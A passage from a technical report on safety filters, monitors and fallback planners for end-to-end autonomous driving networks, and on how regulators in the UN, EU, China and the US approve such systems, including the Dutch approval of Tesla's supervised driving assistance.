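where α is a positive number. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the network's. For many vehicle models, as Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, note, this is a type of optimisation problem that computers solve easily.

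Suppose a car travels at v = 25 metres per second, behind a vehicle travelling at w = 20. Let d be the gap between them, and let the margin be the gap minus the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds:

h = d − 1.8v

If the car accelerates at a, then dh/dt = w − v − 1.8a. The condition therefore becomes

a ≤ [w − v + α(d − 1.8v)] / 1.8.

With α = 0.5 and a gap of 60 metres, h is 15 and the car may accelerate at up to 1.4 metres per second squared. If the gap is 50 metres, h is 5 and the car must brake at at least 1.4 metres per second squared. A network that kept commanding constant speed would be overridden once the gap fell below 55 metres.

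The choice of α determines how smooth the correction is. With α = 0.5, braking begins with a jerk of 1.4 metres per second cubed and peaks at about 1.0 metre per second squared. With α = 2, the filter does not start braking until the gap is 47.5 metres, and the initial jerk rises to 5.6 and the peak deceleration to 1.7. Both choices keep the margin positive.

The guarantee also requires that the car can carry out the command. If both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second with no margin left, and the one in front brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, the filter commands braking of up to 6.6 metres per second squared. The tyres may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road, so engineers would need a more cautious h.

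Lane keeping needs an extra step. If h is the distance from the side of the car to the lane marking, dh/dt is minus the car's sideways speed towards the marking, which the steering can change only gradually. A higher-order barrier function therefore applies the condition twice. With α = 1 both times, it becomes

d²h/dt² + 2 dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

A car that is 0.4 metres from the marking and drifting towards it at 0.3 metres per second must accelerate back towards the centre at at least 0.2 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second with a 3-metre wheelbase, this takes only 0.06 degrees of steering.

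Finding a suitable h is difficult for more complicated systems, and Lindemann and colleagues call the lack of systematic methods for finding one a main bottleneck. They learn h from recordings of safe driving and give conditions under which the learned h is valid. These conditions depend on how densely the recordings cover the possible states and on Lipschitz constants.

### Building the filter into the network

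A filter added after training can disrupt a policy, as Mysore and colleagues found with smoothing filters. In *BarrierNet* (2021), Xiao, Hasani and colleagues made the barrier function the last layer of the network and trained all the layers together. The earlier layers can then learn to give commands that need little correction. They also adjust the equivalent of α to the situation. The guarantee still holds because the margin stays positive even if α varies. In simulated traffic merging and robot navigation, BarrierNet was safe and less cautious than filters with fixed settings.

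Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended this to camera images in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. On a real car, their system followed the lane and avoided both real parked vehicles and ones the researchers had added to the camera images. This is good evidence that such a layer can work outside a simulator, but parked cars are much easier to avoid than moving traffic. The guarantee also depends on correct values for the car's position in the lane and its distance from each obstacle.

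### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Barrier functions don't specify what margin a car should keep. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed rules for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), express ideas such as "keep a safe distance" and "do not cut in recklessly" as formulas. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though others may still crash into it.

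The minimum distance to the vehicle in front is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front one at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case: the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, its hardest possible braking, while the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only bᵣ.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, bᵣ is 4 and b_f is 8. The distance is then

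12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at bᵣ or harder after its response time until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If we assume that the rear car will also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the distance falls from 58 metres to 16. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that road geometry, the state of the vehicle and its surroundings all affect braking, and may change while the car is slowing down. In the example, a 5% downhill slope alone raises the distance from 58 metres to about 68. Allowing for the worst case everywhere can make a car extremely cautious, so they suggest dividing the operational design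 domain into many narrower sets of conditions, each with its own values.

They also extended the formula, because the original compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4. Ignoring the response time, the car needs 56 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50, so the original formula requires a gap of only 6 metres. But the car is faster than the lorry for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 12.5 metres on it, so it would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

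Critics also object to RSS's focus on responsibility, because a car that obeys the distance rules may still be in a crash that a more defensive driver would have avoided. RSS partly addresses this by also requiring a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. That rule is much harder to check than a distance, because it requires predicting the result of every possible manoeuvre.

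### Disagreement between two drivers

RSS and barrier functions need a definition of safety, but a filter can instead compare the policy with another driving system. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) compared the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot with an end-to-end steering network similar to DAVE-2. When the two steering angles differed by more than a set threshold, the system alerted the human driver. The team also ran the system live in a Tesla Model S.

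The disagreement predicted 90.4% of the times that Autopilot handed over control or the driver took it in situations human reviewers judged difficult. An alarm that sounded constantly would reach 100%, so this figure alone is not enough to judge the alarm. The second network learned from 420 hours of recordings in which Autopilot was steering, so it may have copied some of the mistakes it was supposed to reveal.

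In the team's experiment with image classifiers, two networks disagreed on 23.3% of 50,000 images. If a person corrected all of those images, the main network's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen images would reduce it only to 19.3%, so disagreement helps find errors. But the comparison missed 42% of the main network's errors, because the second network made the same ones.

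Disagreement also does not show which system is right. Fridman and colleagues leave that decision to a human, but a person may not have time to make it at motorway speed, and a driverless taxi has no human driver.

### Choosing between a conventional and a learned planner

In a car without a human driver, software has to choose between the network's plan and a fallback. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special reports that in NVIDIA's plan for Alpamayo, what the company calls an arbitration layer makes this choice. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows the car following either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. In its announcement of the software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA describes an end-to-end system for most driving and a parallel "classical safety stack".

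NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when confidence is low, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system", as quoted in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. Neither the brief nor the announcement explains how the arbiter measures confidence or compares the paths. These details matter because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

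*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a similar structure. It combines a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with FlowDrive*, a learned planner that also has some hand-written post-processing. A shared check predicts the motion of the car and of other vehicles, assuming the other vehicles keep their current speed and direction. It rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. An arbiter then scores the remaining paths for safety, progress and comfort, and selects the best. If neither path passes the check, the car makes an emergency stop.

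The table shows results from 1,118 simulated scenarios in nuPlan in which other vehicles reacted to the car. The original planners had their own collision checks, but these worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at 4.05 metres per second squared. The shared check works at all speeds, and the emergency stop brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Score out of 100 |
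|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original check | 25 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive*, original check | 25 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 17 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive*, shared check | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, shared check | 16 | 94.18 |

The shared check and harder braking account for the reduction in collisions. With them in place, adding a second planner improved the driving but made no clear difference to safety. At least one planner's path failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the car could usually follow the other path instead of stopping. In the scenarios with crashed cars on the road, of which there were only ten, each planner scored zero alone and the combination scored 29.8.

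Le Large and colleagues attribute 12 of the remaining 16 collisions to the benchmark, for example because a scenario began when a collision was already unavoidable. They attribute the other four to the simple prediction of other vehicles' motion and to errors in the recorded positions. If the 12 collisions attributed to the benchmark also occurred with the original planners, the check reduced the other collisions from 13 to 4.

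### When the filter's information is wrong

A filter that calculates the distance to a vehicle cannot protect the car from a vehicle that the car has not detected. In the barrier-function example, the calculated margin would be large and the network could accelerate into the vehicle in front, even though the proof about the filter would still be correct. Mosaic's results largely do not test this problem because, as *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out, planners on nuPlan receive the positions of other road users from the benchmark rather than finding them in camera images.

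One remedy for measurement errors, used by Lindemann and colleagues, is to require the barrier condition to hold for every state within a stated error of the estimate. If the measured gap in the example is 60 metres but could be wrong by 5, the filter must use 55 metres, so it no longer permits any acceleration. This works well for small errors but not for a pedestrian the camera misses entirely. It also requires a reliable limit on the error. Developers can estimate one from recorded data, but the estimate may not hold in unfamiliar weather.

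Developers can also give the filter its own sensors, such as radar. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss only one obstacle in 100 million. But if the radar misses 1% of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, then both miss one obstacle in a million, a hundred times as many. The benefit therefore depends on how often the sensors fail together, which is hard to measure because such failures are rare.

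The filter may itself be a learned system. Waymo (2026) rejects purely end-to-end driving because the failures of such systems are hard to understand, and uses a separate "AI-based" system to monitor every path its driving software proposes. A learned monitor can recognise dangers that nobody has expressed as a formula. But engineers must then verify another network, and the two networks may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. A simpler task and different training data would make the monitor more useful, but the evidence that it works would come mainly from testing rather than proof.

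### Abrupt corrections and dangerous stops

A filter that waits until the last moment leaves the network more freedom but corrects it more harshly. A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs 156 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but only 39 metres if it brakes at 8. Mosaic's emergency braking is almost twice as hard as nuPlan's comfort limit allows. A harsh stop is better than a collision, but one triggered by a false alarm can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

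The filter's design can make corrections smoother. With Shi and colleagues' shield, a command that differs from κ by 0.58 passes unchanged, while one that differs by 0.60 becomes κ. A tiny change in the network's output can therefore make the final command jump by about 0.6. A barrier function avoids this jump by choosing the nearest allowed command, so the correction starts from zero. A smaller α makes the correction start earlier and build up more gently, but the filter then intervenes more often.

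Engineers can also limit the jerk of the correction, but they have to include this limit in the proof. If braking builds up evenly over half a second instead of starting at full strength, a car at 25 metres per second needs about 6 more metres to stop.

Stopping is not always safe, for instance on a railway crossing or in a motorway lane. Even on an ordinary road, a stop can be unsafe if the fallback is too simple. Mosaic's emergency stop brakes in a straight line and does not have to pass the collision check. On the 200-metre bend, a car braking this way at 8 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second would stop after 25 metres, about 1.6 metres off its path and partly outside its lane.

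A better fallback would follow the lane while braking, or continue to the hard shoulder. A car could also always keep a recently checked path to a safe stopping place, so it would not have to plan one after a failure. But other vehicles may have moved into that path since it was checked, and finding a free hard shoulder requires working sensors. The fallback therefore becomes harder to prove safe as it handles more situations where braking is not enough.

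## What approval authorities require of learned driving

Even if a manufacturer has smoothed its network, tested it over millions of miles and added a filter to its output, a European approval authority must decide whether that is enough before the car can go on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer makes that decision and the authority checks afterwards.

The rules also depend on whether a human has to supervise the car. With driver assistance, a human does, and remains responsible for the car even with both hands off the wheel. In driverless operation, the software drives and nobody in the car has to watch the road. Regulators call such software an automated driving system.

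### Standards built around components

Industry standards describe how manufacturers can show that a vehicle is safe. They are mostly voluntary, but authorities often accept work done under them as evidence. The oldest of the four main ones, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how hard it would be for people to avoid. A steering motor that turns the wheels hard to one side on a motorway gets the top rating for all three, so the strictest requirements apply. The engineers then assign a safety requirement to each component and list the ways that component could fail. If a sensor could stick at one value, for instance, they may add a second sensor to check it. The strictest requirements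 require that random hardware faults cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours.

A steering network can be dangerous without any hardware or software fault. When Balesni and colleagues' regression network drifted towards side roads, the camera, computer and program may all have been working as designed. Engineers also cannot trace the requirement "stay in the lane" to particular parameters among DAVE-2's 250,000.

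Engineers also learn little about a network like DAVE-2 from the standard's software tests. They measure how much of a program's code the tests have run, because a test can't catch an error in a line it never runs. But such a network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image runs nearly every line.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki pointed out that a training set is an incomplete specification, and that a driver who trusts a capable system too much creates a hazard even if nothing malfunctions. They also found that end-to-end learning conflicts with the standard's assumption that software consists of separate components, and recommended using machine learning only within individual components.

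ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed. It requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, such as glare or worn lane markings, that expose a weakness in the system. They test known conditions and search for others until the remaining risk is acceptable. The designer of a lane finder that detects painted lines can predict that worn paint will cause trouble. Nobody predicted that PilotNet would depend on the fences and banners around a trade-show course. Retraining a network may also remove one such dependence and create another.

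ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, check that the training and test data suit those requirements, and monitor the component in use. This works best for a component with a limited job, such as detecting pedestrians within 50 metres, because the requirement for a component that does all the driving is hardly more specific than "drive safely".

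UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to the whole autonomous product and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a technology or a maximum crash rate, so it accommodates an end-to-end network more easily than ISO 26262 does, but the safety argument is still difficult to make. In the earlier lane-keeping example, a policy given its position to within 10 centimetres provably stayed in its lane. A modular car's safety case could combine that proof with separate tests of how accurately the car measures its position. An end-to-end network has no position estimate to test, so the evidence for the same claim has to come mainly from how the whole car drove.

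Ghalan and colleagues see the same difficulty in all four standards, which assume that engineers can list what might go wrong. They consider this hardest to do for the end-to-end policies that drive best.

### The UN rules for driverless systems

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. Driver assistance is outside their scope. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a manufacturer must:

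- put its safety management through an audit, covering the system's whole life from design to use on the road
- provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk"
- show that its tests meet strict criteria for credibility
- monitor the system's performance continuously once it is in use
- make the vehicle record and store safety-relevant data.

UNECE's announcement, reproduced in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, describes a framework built on the safety case and the safety management system, which is the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards. According to minutes of a March session published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these two elements and on monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

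The phrase "no unreasonable risk" does not set a numerical limit. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the drafts, explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, and it is harder to test against because crash statistics do not separate out careful drivers.

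Guidance in an older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, makes the comparison precise by modelling how a careful driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres before it starts to slow down. Testers can simulate a cut-in and check whether the system avoids every collision that this driver would avoid. But a similar model for a ball rolling into the road would have to include the driver's judgement that a child may follow it, which nobody has managed to specify.

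The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two agreements. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, so the other countries rely on one authority's review of the safety case. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

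The version under the 1958 Agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text of draft Regulation 185 to the agreement's 62 parties on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object.

The international motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) warns against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

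### What the UN rules require of a neural network

None of the listed requirements singles out neural networks, and none calls for an explanation of a network's decisions or a mathematical proof about its output. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral". The drafts did contain a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. In December 2025, two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted a paper to clarify it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

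Under a technology-neutral rule, the authority decides how much evidence to require for a network. A manufacturer may include proofs in its safety case, and the authority may find the case too weak without them.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed more specific rules for AI in vehicles. As summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would regulate a company's processes for data, model development, testing, model changes and monitoring in use, instead of setting technical requirements for the AI itself. Authorities would not need special test procedures for each AI product or have to approve a model again after each update.

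If every update needed a new approval, a manufacturer might take months to deliver a fix for a dangerous fault. However, a systematic process can still produce a worse network, as PilotNet's team found in 2019. Monitoring might catch such a decline, but only after the update has reached customers.

### China and the United States

In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive under certain conditions but may need a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within a defined environment. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that these systems must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task.

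This is close to the UN benchmark, and the standard adds requirements for handing over control. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the car must carry out a predefined manoeuvre that brings it to the safest possible state. A tester can check directly whether this manoeuvre begins, which is much easier than checking whether a network drives like an attentive human.

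US manufacturers certify their own vehicles by declaration. This "self-certification" differs from certification as the term is used elsewhere in this report. The federal safety standards mainly cover a vehicle's equipment and how well it protects people in a crash, and they include no general driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can audit a manufacturer's declaration, investigate defects and order a recall.

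Tesla's Cybercab shows what such an audit covers. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that after the car had entered commercial service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had established that a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals meets standards written for human drivers. The inquiry covered about 1,000 vehicles, and Tesla had until 30 October 2026 to submit sworn engineering information. NHTSA has since proposed dropping the requirement for hand-operated turn signals, hazard lights and high beams in vehicles without manual controls. A car can therefore pass or fail such an audit regardless of how well its network drives.

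### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. It is a driver assistance system, and RDW states that a car with the system "is not self-driving". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors monitor whether they are watching the road and are able to take over immediately. If a driver remains inattentive despite warnings, the system becomes unavailable for a while.

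The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised followed more than 18 months of testing. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) describes it as an approval under UN Regulation 171, which governs assisted driving, with more than 400 individual requirements. But *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) points out that the system does not fully comply with that regulation. The Netherlands therefore used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows an authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is at least as safe as those rules require.

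An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other member states can choose to recognise it. The European Commission can extend it to the whole EU only if the member states vote in favour in a technical committee. Driverless vehicles follow a separate route, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

### The evidence RDW published

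RDW's fullest account is its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June. It reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

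The 1.8 million kilometres are too few to show much about serious crashes. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.9 injuries in that distance, and would have a 42% chance of causing none. RDW may have used more frequent events, such as hard braking or interventions, but it has not published the measures or the results. The test vehicles may also have had trained drivers, who would probably supervise the system more carefully than ordinary owners.

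By the time of the June account, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". At the US rates, human drivers would cause an average of about 11 injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. The record is encouraging if RDW would count any injury as a relevant incident, but RDW does not define the term. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths, because cars as dangerous as the average US driver would have an 85% chance of causing none over the same distance. It is also unclear from RDW's wording whether the distance includes driving with the system switched off.

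RDW also weakened its conclusion. In April it described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June as "at least as safe as" them. Both times it gave strict monitoring of the driver as the reason, so its conclusions apply to the driver and the software together and do not establish how safely the network would drive alone.

### The safety council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based non-profit, objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), includes nine questions for RDW. The table compares several of these questions with RDW's two public statements.

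| ETSC's question | RDW's public statements |
|---|---|
| Does the system improve safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires? | It makes "a positive contribution to road safety"; no data published |
| How quickly do drivers react with their hands off the wheel? | Sensors monitor eyes and hands; no reaction times published |
| Did testing include other EU countries? | Data came from driving "in Europe"; no breakdown by country |
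| Did RDW test the system at night? | Tests covered varied traffic, roads and weather; night not mentioned |
| How does RDW monitor the system in use? | Tesla reports monthly instead of annually |
| Did RDW consider the US investigations? | The US and European versions are not comparable |

RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. That may justify withholding the software's design, but it is a weaker reason for withholding summary figures such as crash rates or reaction times.

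RDW and ETSC also make different comparisons. Article 39 requires the system to be as safe as the existing rules demand, so RDW compares it with other driver assistance. ETSC wants to know whether a car is safer with the system than without it. It cites US research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving adds to the benefit of automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention. RDW's comparison with Teslas that lacked the system could help answer ETSC's question if RDW published the results.

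The US investigations concern failures to obey red lights and to warn the driver when glare or another problem degrades the cameras. ETSC accepts that the European software is different but considers the findings relevant. If RDW is right that the versions are not comparable, the system's much longer American driving record cannot be used as evidence for the European version either.

ETSC's most serious concern is that drivers will come to trust the system too much. In a letter to national ministers, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), ETSC notes that US crash investigators linked such overreliance to two fatal crashes. It argues that a test track cannot show how attentive people will be after months of ordinary use. A smoother, more capable network could make this problem worse, since drivers who rarely have to intervene have less reason to stay alert. The monitoring should help, but RDW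 has published no figures on how much.

ETSC also objected that the technical committee meets behind closed doors. If the committee authorises the system, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the general rules, so a vote on one product could change the rules for all such products. ETSC asked for a public debate first. It also pointed out that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving such systems.

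ETSC cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW says it checked the data for completeness and accuracy, which partly answers the concern, but outsiders cannot repeat the check.

### Changes before the EU vote

Several governments made their support conditional on changes. The original European version let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. A car at that speed has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy as at the limit. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved a 10% margin on 3 November, which reduces the top speed on that street to 55 km/h.

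The margin now also resets to zero each time the car starts, according to Jakobi. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. These changes concern the speed setting, the supervision of the driver and the name, which an authority can specify exactly and check, but they do not directly address how the network steers.

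Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that Germany's transport ministry backed EU-wide approval in October. France, which had first opposed the system and then announced its own tests, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour. The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, so if both had voted against, approval would have needed the votes of almost every other country.

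As of 5 December 2026, the committee is due to meet on 15 December. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. By Jakobi's count, twelve states have recognised the Dutch approval so far. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. According to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi, all the parties involved still consider technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

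### Whether an end-to-end network can be certified

The Dutch decision shows that an authority can certify a system based on an end-to-end network when an attentive driver has to supervise it. It does not settle whether such a system should be certified to drive alone. Cybercabs already drive alone in Texas, but US law did not require federal approval first.

Developers of end-to-end systems generally want authorities to judge the driving rather than the design. In *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve called for "a recipe for driving with machine learning" to replace the traditional hand-designed modules. The argument for judging such a system by its results is that people ultimately care about crashes, and readable modules do not guarantee good driving. The UN rules suit this view because a manufacturer can base its safety case largely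 on tests and fleet data.

The main objection is that this evidence is slow to collect and quickly out of date. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye calculated in their 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that showing a rate of one fatal crash per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. According to Ghalan and colleagues, the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and Michael Wagner argued in 2018 that vehicle-level testing alone cannot provide enough confidence for deployment.

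Mobileye wants separate components that can check each other. In 2024, it described a design in which a guardian checks the primary system's plan and switches to a fallback if it finds the plan unsafe. The car follows a dangerous plan only if two of the three parts fail together. If each part fails independently once in a thousand cases, this happens about three times in a million, because there are three possible pairs. An assessor could then test each part to a much lower standard than the whole car has to meet. As with the camera and radar in the earlier example, the calculation greatly underestimates the risk if the same situations cause more than one part to fail.

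Waymo combines elements of both positions. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's safety case, which aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk" and covers the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour on the road and its operation in service. But Waymo rejects purely end-to-end driving and has a separate system check every proposed path. It therefore accepts that fleet data and a safety case can justify driverless operation, but does not consider a single unchecked network a good basis for them.

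Koopman's further objection applies to modular cars as well. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and William Widen criticised industry standards for concentrating on "specifically identified hazards". A driverless car also meets situations that nobody identified, has to detect when it has left its operational design domain, and must obey the law. On this view, a low average crash rate would not make a car acceptable if it ran red lights or put pedestrians at greater risk than human drivers do.

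Researchers who favour proofs want authorities to have evidence that does not depend on which situations occurred in testing. Ghalan and colleagues propose adding bounds on a network's steering to the safety case, alongside simulation. Calculating these bounds requires the network's trained parameters, which a road test does not need. An authority such as RDW already receives confidential information from manufacturers, so it could in principle obtain the parameters and repeat the calculation itself, including after every update, without waiting for the new version to drive millions of kilometres.

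But the authority would first have to decide what to prove. Ghalan and colleagues' bounds cover steering in a simulator at 20 mph without traffic, for networks that are tiny by current standards, and ETSC's nine questions are all broader than that. Such a bound could support one claim in a safety case, for example that fog of any strength changes the steering by less than a stated amount on a particular road. The claim that drivers stay attentive would still need evidence from drivers.
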